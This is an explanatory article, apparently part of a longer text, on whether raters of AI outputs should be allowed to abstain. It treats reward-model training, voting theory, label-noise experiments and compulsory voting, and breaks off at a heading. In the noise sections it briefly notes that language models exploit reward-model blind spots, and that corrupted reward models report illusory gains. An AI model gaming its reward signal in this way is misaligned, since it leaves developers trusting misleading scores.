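# Abstention and forced judgment in feedback collection

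## What it means to abstain from a judgment

Developers of AI systems ask people, and increasingly other AI systems, to judge what their models produce. They use these judgments to train the models, choose between them and monitor them in use. A *rater*, a person or AI system asked to judge an item, will sometimes have no answer to give. The designer of the feedback scheme has to decide beforehand whether the rater must answer anyway, is free to decline, or gains or loses something by declining. *Abstention* is any failure to give a substantive judgment when asked for one, whether or not it shows up in the data.

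### How raters judge AI outputs

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two basic formats. In single-output grading, a rater marks one answer for some property, such as helpfulness or toxicity. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and says which is preferable. Comparisons became the preferred format in training partly because numerical grades caused problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI experiment that began with ratings from 1 to 10. The team abandoned them because good labelers used the scale differently, scores drifted as the model changed, and a lazy labeler could pass the quality checks when most scores were 7 or 8. Labelers were instead asked to pick the best of four texts.

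An *AI judge* is a language model used as a rater. It usually gets the same kind of form as a human rater. One scoring template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accepts only a whole number from 1 to 10, and the prompt in *Beyond the Binary* (2024) tells the judge to return only "Choice: A" or "Choice: B".

The best-known use of all this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, gives a typical formula for the middle step:

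loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the answer the rater chose, y_r the one the rater rejected, r the reward model's score, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by pushing the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, so every record needs both a chosen and a rejected answer. A rater who reports "unsure" supplies neither, and the developer must drop the record or change the formula.

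Judgments are also used to compare models, usually by the share of pairs that one model wins, and to monitor them. Guerdan and colleagues consider judges that decide which outputs to let through and judges that estimate how common a fault is. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, adds the curation of machine-written training data. AI judges have not replaced people everywhere. According to Lambert, they make scoring cheap, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

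### Five reasons behind one button

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she may take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Answer A says in two sentences that she should check with a pharmacist first and that paracetamol is usually the safer choice. Answer B gives the same advice and then explains at length how ibuprofen affects blood pressure and the kidneys. All five raters who compare the answers press "unsure".

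Suppose five raters abstain from choosing between two chatbot answers, A and B. One knows no pharmacology and cannot tell whether B's explanation is true. A nurse has checked both answers, finds the advice equally sound and has no preference. A teacher thinks A suits a patient in a hurry and B a patient who wants to understand, but the prompt does not reveal which kind of patient is asking. A man at the end of his shift has not finished reading B. The last rater believes that no chatbot should give this kind of advice, and that preferring either answer would endorse it. The log records all five abstentions identically, though they call for quite different action.

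| Reason for abstaining | What the entry is evidence about | What the designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | The rater | Send the pair to a pharmacist |
| Sees no difference | The pair | Record a tie |
| Finds several answers reasonable | The question or the criterion | Specify the user, or let raters mark every acceptable option |
| Will not make the effort | The working conditions | Shorten the task, pay better, check the work |
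| Objects to the question | The task itself | Reword it, withdraw it or record the objection |

The nurse's case involves a *tie*, a verdict that neither answer is better. A rater can be completely sure of a tie, and it becomes abstention only when the form has no option for it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set for AI judges, human raters called between 2% and 34% of pairs a tie on overall quality, depending on the language, but 86% to 99% on safety, presumably because most pairs held two harmless answers. Without a tie option, nearly all of those safety verdicts would have been arbitrary picks.

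The teacher faces what Guerdan and colleagues call an *indeterminate* item, one for which more than one rating is reasonable. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish such conflict from indifference. If a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, nobody has a reason to spare one over the other. If it will hit either your mother or a thousand people, you have strong reasons on both sides. A forced comparison records a preference in both cases. *Beyond the Binary* separated the two with only two questions, whether the prompt has a single correct response and whether the two responses differ clearly.

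Reluctance to work and reluctance to judge are both well documented. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read, found that they tend to skip the later part of a response, but that those who read less did not disagree more. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) draw on psychology and philosophy to list further motives, including disliking both options, being attracted to both, and not wanting to "play god".

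Real forms often merge these reasons. The weakest of the four labels in *Llama 2* was "negligibly better / unsure", which covered both raters who saw hardly any difference and raters who had no idea. Meta's reward models agreed with the raters' choice on only 52% to 55% of those pairs. On pairs labelled "significantly better", the helpfulness model agreed with raters 81% of the time on helpfulness data, and the safety model 94% of the time on safety data. These figures don't show how much of the near-chance agreement came from near-ties and how much from raters who didn't know. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta named the weakest label "marginally better" for its next generation, though some of the raters who used it were probably still unsure. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a separate tie label, but it also has "Both bad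 / cannot judge", which combines a definite verdict with an abstention.

Even a plain "not applicable" can mislead. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a set of rated dialogues that included a question about the system's recovery from errors. Most raters who answered N/A meant that no error had occurred, so the numerical scores probably came mainly from raters who had seen one.

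*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, has the most careful scheme of this group. Before rating anything, raters flag tasks that need coding skill they were not hired for, fluency in another language or knowledge of recent events, as well as tasks that ask for medical or legal advice. Flagged tasks get no rating, so the ibuprofen pair would have been excluded at this stage. For the remaining tasks, raters either use a six-step scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, with no tie, or choose "Neither response is valid". A single vote for that last option, out of three to five, removes the item. Some average ratings still rounded to zero, a tie score that no rater could have given, and the team left those items out of reward-model training.

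### Four rules for the unsure rater

Under *forced choice*, the rater must pick one of the substantive options. Ziegler and colleagues gave their labelers no way to decline. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates training from human feedback, instructed annotators to mark one answer "slightly better" even when the two differed only in punctuation. About 18% of the preferences carried that label, and the experiments counted them like any others. A *forced judgment* is an answer from a rater who would have abstained if the form had allowed it.

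*Free abstention* lets the rater decline to judge without gain or loss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend this rule for RLHF in *Position*. They would offer raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, track how often raters use it, and not penalize them for it.

In *paid abstention*, workers are paid something for declining to judge. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) warns that workers who earn as much for "unsure" as for a label may choose "unsure" every time, and proposes paying more for a label that matches the consensus.

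Under *penalized abstention*, a rater who declines to judge loses pay, score or standing. Whether abstention is penalized or free depends on the rest of the contract. If a platform pays per label and nothing for a skipped item, skipping carries no formal penalty, but the rater isn't paid for the time spent reading the item.

Raters can still abstain without an "abstain" button, by guessing. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a *non-attitude*. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes, an RLHF dataset typically holds the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one, so a guess can't be told apart from a real judgment. AI judges also guess, and not always at random. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models faced preference questions whose premises did not settle the answer, and they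 relied on habits such as alphabetical order.

Raters can also quit. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) observes that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, are penalized for bad work but hardly at all for quitting. Of 681 workers who took up a fact-checking task in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), 355 abandoned it, 126 failed the quality checks and 200 finished. Not all of the 355 were avoiding a hard judgment, since 184 workers left right after the opening questionnaire. But difficulty does seem to be a common reason for quitting. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers looked for bugs in computer code. Of the 106 who gave reasons for quitting, 69 found the task too difficult, 11 too long and 7 too boring.

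### Noise or gaps

*Coverage* is the share of items that receive a judgment, or of raters who give one. The *edge* of a two-way judgment measures how far it beats a coin flip. It equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance that the judgment is right, so a judgment that is right 75% of the time has an edge of 0.5.

Suppose a rater sees 100 pairs, is right 90% of the time on 60 of them, and has no idea about the other 40. Under forced choice, the rater labels every pair and gets about 74 right (54 from knowledge and 20 from luck), an edge (share right minus share wrong) of 0.48. Under free abstention, if the rater skips exactly the 40 unknown pairs, coverage falls to 60% and the edge on the rest rises to 0.8. The forced labels add about 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Those labels add noise but no bias if the rater guesses at random, but if the rater guesses by picking the longer answer, the reward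 model learns to favor length.

The smaller dataset looks better, but its weakness is the pairs it lacks. If the 40 missing pairs are all the medical ones, the reward model learns nothing about medicine, and anyone who checks it on the remaining labels will not notice. This is a form of the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier human decision determines which cases have a label. Developers also create such gaps themselves. For example, *ResponseRank* (2025) used a human preference dataset in which 26% of the annotations were ties, and ignored the ties in both training and testing.

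Neither cost comes entirely from the rule. Raters are inconsistent even when they have a middle option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared answers on a scale that included "about the same". When they repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of them. A missing judgment is also informative if the form records it. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, a learner that could use reports of indecision needed considerably fewer questions to work out what a person wanted.

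### What elections can and cannot teach

Some countries fine citizens who don't vote and others make voting optional, so researchers can study forced and voluntary choice on a larger scale than any rating scheme allows. Elections and rating schemes also share the problem of how to count abstentions. McElfresh and colleagues imagine sixteen people who favor X over Y by 10 to 6 when they must choose one. When the same people can also choose "indecision", 4 choose X, 5 choose Y, and 7 are undecided. Y now wins whether the undecided votes are dropped or split evenly.

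In the experiment, 60 participants had to choose between two hypothetical patients who needed a kidney in each of 15 cases, while 62 others could opt for a coin flip instead. The forced group gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient. In the other group, that patient's share was 89% when coin-flip choices were excluded and 77% when they were split evenly between the two patients, so neither method reproduced the forced result. If the two groups were otherwise alike, undecided participants would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, which is a weaker preference than decided participants showed but still above an even split.

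The comparison with voting is limited because voters express interests as well as beliefs. Someone can vote for the party that will cut her taxes without being mistaken about anything, but a rater who approves code that does not run has made a mistake. A standard argument for compulsory voting is that the interests of people who stay at home go uncounted. This argument has little force for contractors who check code, but it has more where raters stand in for the public on matters of taste or value. People who collect ratings can also test their raters, whereas a secret ballot rules out testing voters. The company that supplied labelers to Ziegler and colleagues mixed in comparisons on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

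Elections and rating panels also differ in size. A million voters who toss coins will typically shift the margin by about a thousand votes, or 0.1% of their number. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters per item, and Ziegler and colleagues sent one query in twenty to five labelers. On a panel of three, if the two informed members disagree, the third member's guess determines the verdict. A reward model is trained on many thousands of comparisons, so random guesses can still average out in training even when they make the verdict on a single pair unreliable. Guesses that follow a shared habit, such as ticking the top name on the ballot or choosing the longer of two answers, do not average out, no matter how many there are.

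## What uninformed answers do to a verdict or a trained model

Political scientists call the belief that random guesses average out the miracle of aggregation. The argument is that if people who know nothing vote at random, they split evenly, and the people who know something decide the result. Keith Jakee and Guang-Zhen Sun challenged this in a 2006 model of compulsory voting. In their model, a *reluctant voter*, who votes only because it is compulsory, may cast a *random vote*, a valid vote for any candidate, just to comply. As Fry, Jakee and Kenneally (2009) summarize the model in *How Safe are “Safe” Seats?*, compulsion raises the proportion of random votes, and the less popular candidate then wins by chance more often than under voluntary voting.

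Random votes split evenly on average but seldom exactly, so they can change the result of a close vote. Suppose 100 informed voters split 52 to 48, and 100 more people vote by tossing a coin. The trailing candidate wins if they get 53 or more of the coin-toss votes, which happens about 31% of the time. If they get exactly 52, which happens about 7% of the time, the vote is tied. The candidate the informed voters preferred would always have won without the random votes, but now wins only 62% of the time. Half the electorate is an extreme share of random voters; the next section covers measured rates.

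The number of voters matters because the informed lead grows in proportion to it, while the typical shift from coin tosses (one standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of tosses.

| Informed votes, split 52–48 | Coin-toss votes | Informed lead | Typical random shift | Result reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 0.003% |
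| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | practically never |

So the miracle of aggregation works only when the electorate is large and the lead is clear. A million coin-tossers overturn a lead of 500 votes about 31% of the time, about as often as a hundred overturn a lead of 4. Most rating panels are far smaller than any group in the table.

Fry and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Jakee and Sun by changing one assumption. They suppose that compelled voters would split between two candidates just as willing voters do. Compulsion then only enlarges the sample, which makes the leader more likely to win. When turnout rises from 64 voters to 100, the standard deviation of her vote share falls by a fifth, since √(64/100) = 4/5. They call the assumption a reasonable starting point, arguing that nobody has a prior reason to expect abstainers to differ, but concede that the analysis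 would need changing if abstainers do.

Their example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. If each of the 64 willing voters has a 60% chance of favoring the leader, she loses about 5% of the time (counting a tie as half a loss). Compelling the other 36 to vote lowers her risk to 2% if each of them also has a 60% chance of favoring her, but raises it to 10% if that chance is 50%. At some value between 50% and 60%, compelling them doesn't change her risk.

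### The break-even point for forced answers

With raters, the right answer takes the place of the leading candidate. Suppose N raters judge one item with two possible verdicts. A share c of them are confident and have edge e1. The rest would abstain if they could, and have edge e2 when forced to answer. All votes count equally, and the raters' errors are independent.

Score each vote +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A rater's average score is then the edge, and the majority is right when the total is above zero. The chance of that depends on how many standard deviations the expected total lies above zero. A single vote has variance 1 − e², which is close to 1 when edges are small, so the standard deviation of the total is roughly the square root of the number of votes. That gives:

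only the confident answer: cN·e1 / √(cN) = √N · √c·e1

everyone answers: N·(c·e1 + (1 − c)·e2) / √N = √N · (c·e1 + (1 − c)·e2)

Forcing helps when the second quantity exceeds the first, which means (1 − c)·e2 > (√c − c)·e1. Because 1 − c equals (1 − √c)(1 + √c), the condition simplifies to:

e2 > e1 · √c / (1 + √c)

Suppose half the raters are confident and right 70% of the time, an edge of 0.4. To break even, the other half need an edge of about 0.166, so they must be right about 58% of the time, or 59% using the exact variances instead of the small-edge approximation. By the same calculation, the break-even point for the election with 64 willing voters is about 54.5%.

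| Share of raters who are confident (70% accurate) | Accuracy the others need, by the approximation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 60% |

When few raters are confident, reluctant raters need a smaller edge for forcing to help, because a verdict based on few votes gains more from additional ones. The edge they need never exceeds half the confident raters' edge, at least while edges are small. If the reluctant raters guess at random (e2 = 0), forcing always hurts, and the designer has to recruit 1/c times as many raters to make up for it, or twice as many if half of all raters are guessing.

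Such approximations are unreliable for panels of three or five, but an exact rule exists for a common case. When two raters join an odd-sized panel of equally accurate members, they change the verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. If each panelist has accuracy p, the majority in a one-vote split is right with probability p, whatever the panel's size. The newcomers therefore help only if their odds of being right exceed the square root of a panelist's odds. For 70% panelists, newcomers must be at least 60.4% accurate, close to what the approximation gives. For 90% panelists, they must be at least 75% accurate, noticeably more than the 70% that half the edge would suggest. Two raters who answer by coin toss lower the majority's accuracy from 78% to 72% when they join three raters of 70% accuracy.

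All of this is consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the best-known theorem about majorities. Under the theorem, if voters err independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews later work that extends the result, under mild conditions, to voters of unequal ability whose average accuracy exceeds one half. A crowd split equally between raters who are right 70% of the time and raters who toss a coin has an average accuracy of 60%, so its majority also approaches certainty as the crowd grows. But the theorem describes the limit, and a rating scheme has a budget for only so many raters. *Optimum committee size* (Karotkin and Paroush, 2003) treats the choice of size as a tradeoff between quality and quantity, in which a committee can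 grow past its best size if each new member is weaker than the last. Feld and Grofman describe the choice in terms of a "root" group that already makes the decisions and a supplementary group that might join. Forced judgment fits that description well, since the confident raters are the root group and everyone who would have pressed "unsure" is the supplementary group.

Using either result requires knowing something about how accurate the reluctant raters are. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) similarly argues that the theorem's conclusion holds either almost surely or almost never, depending on which way the available evidence about voters' competence leans. People who cite the theorem to justify trusting a crowd have usually assumed the favorable case.

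### What an "unsure" costs

So far abstentions have been free. In *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, Yao-Xiang Ding and Zhi-Hua Zhou count each one as a full unit of cost, the same as a label, and ask how many workers a platform must pay to get one right verdict by majority vote. The main terms of their two answers are:

without an unsure option: 1 / (2μ − 1)²

with an unsure option: 1 / ((2T − 1)²·η)

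Here μ is the crowd's average ability, meaning the average chance that a worker's label is correct, so 2μ − 1 is the average edge. T is the ability a worker must reach to answer, and 2T − 1 is the smallest edge among those who do. η is the share of workers who reach that threshold. Dividing by η accounts for abstentions, because if only half the workers answer, each label costs two payments.

In the earlier crowd, where half the workers are right 70% of the time and half toss coins, average ability is 0.6, so the first term is 1/0.04 = 25. With T = 0.7 and η = 0.5, the second is 1/(0.16 × 0.5) = 12.5, so the unsure option halves the cost. If the weaker half are right 60% of the time instead, the first term falls to about 11 and forcing answers becomes cheaper. When every worker who answers has ability exactly T, the two terms are equal at 2μ − 1 = (2T − 1)·√η, which is the break-even rule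 with η in place of c.

These terms describe how the number of workers needed grows, but they are poor estimates of the number itself. The full bounds also contain constants and a factor that depends on δ, the tolerated chance of a wrong verdict. For the crowd with coin-tossers and δ = 5%, the bound is about 170 workers without the unsure option and about 193 with it, which reverses the order of the main terms. This happens because both bounds only guarantee that a certain number of workers is enough, and the bound with the option is looser. A direct calculation with the normal approximation gives roughly 65 workers without the option and 28 with it, so here the main terms are a better guide than the full bounds.

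The result also depends on whether abstentions cost money. For a platform that pays only for labels and can always find another worker, η drops out of the second term. The unsure option then wins whenever the workers who answer are better than average, because the platform can replace every abstainer at no charge. But a laboratory with twelve salaried pharmacists pays as much for an abstention as for an answer, and has no replacement waiting.

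Ding and Zhou's first analysis assumes that the platform can see each worker's ability and turn away those below T. A real platform can only set a *confidence threshold* and ask workers to answer when their confidence is above it and abstain otherwise. The second analysis therefore assumes that able workers are more likely than others to feel confident, and that workers report honestly, which depends on how the platform pays them. Ding and Zhou also add a short screening stage with *gold questions*, which are items with known answers. Only workers who get all of them right continue.

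If confidence were unrelated to ability, the workers who answered would be no more accurate than the crowd as a whole, and the main term would become 1/((2μ − 1)²·η). The platform would pay for abstentions without getting better answers. Ding and Zhou tested the theory only on simulated workers, so their results cannot show whether real workers know when they are right. They simulated three crowds with an average ability of 0.52 and different spreads, and screened every worker with a single gold question. The unsure option beat simple voting in all three crowds, by more where abilities varied more. These crowds suit the option unusually well, because when the average edge, 2μ − 1, is only 0.04, excluding most workers loses very little.

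### Marking the doubtful votes

A designer who knows how accurate each vote is does not have to choose between counting a doubtful vote in full and throwing it away. If two verdicts are equally likely at the outset, an independent vote from a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favor of that rater's verdict by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, so the best rule gives each vote the weight

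w = log( p / (1 − p) )

and picks the verdict with the larger total. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, derive this rule for independent voters. A rater with 70% accuracy gets a weight of 0.85, one with 55% gets 0.20, and a coin-tosser gets zero. A rater who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that vote for the other side.

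Under these weights a forced judgment cannot make the verdict worse, because a judgment that carries no information counts for nothing. Even a weak vote can help. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* points out that a group that gives some weight to its less able members can do better than one that follows its best expert, because the weaker members decide when the strongest disagree. Two raters with 80% accuracy and a third with 60% together reach the right verdict 83% of the time, compared with 80% for either of the first two alone.

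Uninformed answers make a verdict less reliable when they can't be told apart from informed ones and so count equally. Suppose half of 100 raters are 70% accurate and half are 55% accurate. If the weaker half abstain, the verdict from the other 50 votes is the baseline. If everyone must answer and all votes count equally, the verdict is only as reliable as one from a panel of about 72 with the same mix of raters, where the weaker half abstain. If the votes are properly weighted by accuracy, it is as reliable as one from a panel of about 105 with abstention.

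The weights don't need to be precise. In this example, the formula gives a doubtful vote a bit less than a quarter of the weight of a confident one, but any weight up to about 0.45 beats discarding it. So a form that requires an answer and then has raters mark whether they were guessing keeps nearly all the benefit of both rules, if raters respond honestly. Meta's "negligibly better / unsure" label is a crude version of this. The gain is small, however, and reading an answer carefully enough to be right 55% of the time takes as long as any other reading, so some designers will reasonably prefer to spend the time on another item.

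### Guesses that lean the same way

All of these results assume that errors are independent. Suppose the 100 uninformed voters in the first example share a slight lean, so that each has a 55% chance of picking the trailing candidate, perhaps because his name comes first on the ballot. The result then reverses 69% of the time instead of 31%. With 1,000 informed and 1,000 uninformed voters, it reverses 97% of the time, and with a million of each, it reverses every time. Adding voters makes a reversal less likely when the uninformed guess at random, but more likely when they share a lean like this one.

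A lean can do this damage even if it favors neither side over the long run. If 60 of 100 raters are 70% accurate and the other 40, who have no idea which answer is better, guess independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. Suppose instead that all 40 choose the longer answer, on items where the longer answer is better exactly half the time. Each of them is still right 50% of the time, so a check on individual accuracy would show no difference. But they now vote as a block of 40 on each item, while the informed raters' correct votes outnumber their wrong ones by only 24 on average. The block therefore nearly always determines the majority, which is right about half the time.

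Forty runs of one AI judge that settles doubtful pairs by alphabetical order would behave like this, as would forty people who can see earlier votes and copy them when unsure. Log-odds weights would remove the block's influence in the example, because each member is right half the time and so gets a weight of zero. They work less well when the shared habit is slightly better than chance. Forty raters with 55% accuracy get a combined weight of about 8, as if each had judged separately, but if they copy one another perfectly, their votes should together get the weight of a single vote, 0.20. Shapley and Grofman go on to consider such interdependencies, but a designer can correct for them only after finding out which raters tend to vote together. Free abstention would have kept many of these votes out of the count, which is a stronger argument for an "unsure" option than the reduction in random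 noise.

### Training on pairs labelled once

Most pairs in a reward model's training data carry a single label, so uninformed answers don't average out within a pair as they can across a panel. The formula that connects labels to scores determines how an uninformed label affects the model.

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which analysts have long used to rank sports teams. Each contestant has a score r, and the chance that A beats B is:

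P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The probability that A wins depends only on the difference in scores. A difference of 0 means even odds, 0.85 means A wins 70% of the time, and 2.2 means 90%. The training loss in the first section is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rater's chosen answer wins. Minimizing it finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

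Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that reward modelling is far from the original use of the Bradley-Terry model. A public leaderboard of 130 chatbots used more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. Reward modelling compares individual answers, and each answer typically appears in only one comparison. No method could estimate a separate score for every answer from so little data. The reward model instead computes scores from features of the text, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of similar answers. Averaging still happens, but across similar pairs.

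When two answers are equally good, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of winning, so careful raters as a group would split evenly. A coin flip produces labels with the same distribution. Over many such pairs, the flips raise scores as often as they lower them, and the best-fitting score difference stays at zero. The designer has wasted money on the labels but hasn't taught the model anything false.

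Unequal pairs fare worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters prefer A with probability p, and a share g of the labels are coin flips, then A wins with probability

p′ = (1 − g)·p + g/2

If p = 90% and g = 40%, A wins only 74% of the time, and the learned difference shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05. The order stays the same because p′ is above one half whenever p is. If guessing were equally common on all kinds of pairs, the reward model would still rank answers correctly, but with smaller differences between their scores. A developer who knew g could build the formula into the loss and recover the original difference, though this would require more data.

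Guessing is rarely spread that evenly. Suppose that careful raters prefer an accurate medical answer to an inaccurate one 90% of the time, and a longer answer to a shorter one 70% of the time. Accuracy then adds 2.2 points to an answer's score, and length adds 0.85. Anybody can see which answer is longer, but most raters cannot check the pharmacology, so suppose that 60% of the labels on medical accuracy are coin flips. The accurate answer then wins only 66% of those comparisons, and accuracy adds only 0.66 points. If the two scores simply add up, the reward model scores a long inaccurate answer above a short accurate one. The model acquires this bias even though every guess was unbiased, because the guesses weakened only the preference for accuracy.

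In practice, a large network can depart from the formula by fitting individual labels instead of averaging them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorize wrong labels, and that the language model in training then exploits the resulting blind spots. The paper estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noise. Such estimates are hard to interpret because preferences are partly subjective, and a label that looks wrong may reflect a minority preference.

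Near-equal pairs also make careless raters hard to detect. Liu and colleagues find that in three of the four preference datasets they examined, most pairs lie close to an even split. On such pairs, a diligent rater and one who answers at random produce much the same labels. Even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater to tell the two apart with reasonable reliability. The guesses that do least harm to the reward model are therefore also the hardest to catch, and a rater whose guesses are not caught may later guess on pairs where it does more harm.

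### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers have tested this by corrupting labels on purpose, but their percentages do not measure the same thing. A random guess between two labels is wrong only half the time, so swapping 20% of the labels produces about as many errors as guessing on 40% of them. Swapping 50% leaves no information.

The mildest results come from noise that falls mainly on close pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions. Performance followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend under noise, but only with more comparisons. This is consistent with the idea that such errors require more data but don't change the direction of learning. The Bradley-Terry model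 makes errors rare on clear pairs, whereas a tired rater who guesses at random on every pair gets clear ones wrong as often as close ones.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closer to forced guessing. Its reward model learns from labels on a seven-step scale, and the experimenters replaced some labels with steps chosen at random. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average score was 0.843 with clean labels. Performance stayed level with that baseline when a quarter of the labels were random, and the model still learned something useful when half were. Shifting labels by one step hardly changed the score, which stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when the experimenters shifted every label. Whether raters get the direction of a preference right seems to matter much more than whether they agree on its strength.

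Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human raters, so the true scores were known. They made errors more likely on pairs close in quality, as psychologists would expect of people, and varied the overall error rate from 5% to 38%. With fewer than 10% of labels wrong, the Bradley-Terry model did best. With more errors, a simpler method that classifies each answer separately as a winner or loser declined less. They also made pairs of similar quality from the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, and training on these often failed to produce a useful reward model. Comparing answers to different prompts, which differ more in quality, fixed much of the problem. So a designer who sees many "unsure" responses can change the response form or show raters pairs that are easier to tell apart.

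Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped some of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's margin, the average gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers, halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. The larger model's margin halved at about 33%. Since a random guess is wrong half the time, those rates correspond to guessing on roughly a third and two thirds of all labels. The formula for p′ predicts that small differences halve when half the labels are guesses, a rate between the two results.

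Accuracy on held-out pairs gave little warning. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points, and it stayed above 61% up to a swap rate of 30%. This fits the theory, in which guesses shrink differences before they upset the order. Other measures revealed more:

| Labels swapped | Share of guesses with the same error rate | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation of score with length |
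|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 0.29 |

With half the labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 44% of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. The growing correlation with length resembles the medical example, in that easily detected qualities account for more of the score as noise obscures the subtler ones. The model was not instructed to score long answers higher, and the swaps were random.

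Wu's swapping experiment is evidence about systematic error on close pairs, so it doesn't contradict the claim that guesses on those pairs do little harm. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%. A rater who guesses on close pairs still gets about half of them right. Getting them all wrong would take a rater who can tell which answer is slightly better and consistently picks the other, or a shared habit that happens to work against the better answer. The experiment also suggests that a reward model can learn a good deal from close pairs when their labels are sound, which is a reason not to discard every hesitant judgment.

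Wu also tested the corrupted models in use. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, a reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the clean reward model then scored that answer. Selection improved the answers less as corruption rose. With half the labels swapped, the selected answer was no better than one drawn at random, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Statistical tests can detect the problem even at 10% corruption, but they require either several retrained models or a reference model known to be clean. A team that has collected only forced answers has no clean labels to train such a reference model with.

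## How people vote when they are made to vote

Whether forced answers improve a verdict depends on how accurate they are and whether they lean the same way. Elections under compulsory voting are the largest source of evidence on both points. Singh (2022), in *Does Compulsory Voting Affect How Voters Choose?*, counts about 25 countries that require voting, including Australia, Belgium, Singapore and most Latin American democracies.

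### What the law compels

Brazil is the largest democracy with compulsory voting. Its constitution makes voting mandatory for people over 18 and optional for those who are 16 or 17, over 70 or illiterate. Anyone who fails to vote and doesn't justify the absence to an electoral judge within 30 days pays a fine of 3% to 10% of the regional minimum wage, according to the electoral code reproduced in *Online Appendix for Compulsory Voting Can Increase Political Inequality* (Cepaluni and Hidalgo, 2016).

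Enforcement varies widely between countries. In *Compulsory Voting, (In)equality, and Quality of the Vote*, Dassonneville, Hooghe and Miller (2016) report turnout above 90% in Belgium and Australia, which enforce the rule strictly, and 68% in Paraguay, where most citizens know that the authorities no longer do. Such knowledge seems to be unusual. In *Citizens Under Compulsory Voting*, Dassonneville, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) studied Australia, Belgium and Brazil, and found that most voters don't know how their country enforces its rules.

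Compulsory voting laws require people to turn up, but not to choose a candidate. The ballot is secret, so officials can't check whether a voter picked anyone. Brazilian voting machines have a button for a blank vote, and a voter can also cast a null vote by typing a number that belongs to no candidate or party. A rating scheme would be equivalent if raters had to open every item but could press "unsure" without penalty. Compulsory voting is therefore milder than forced choice, and anyone who votes at random under it could have cast a blank or null vote instead.

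### Blank and spoiled ballots

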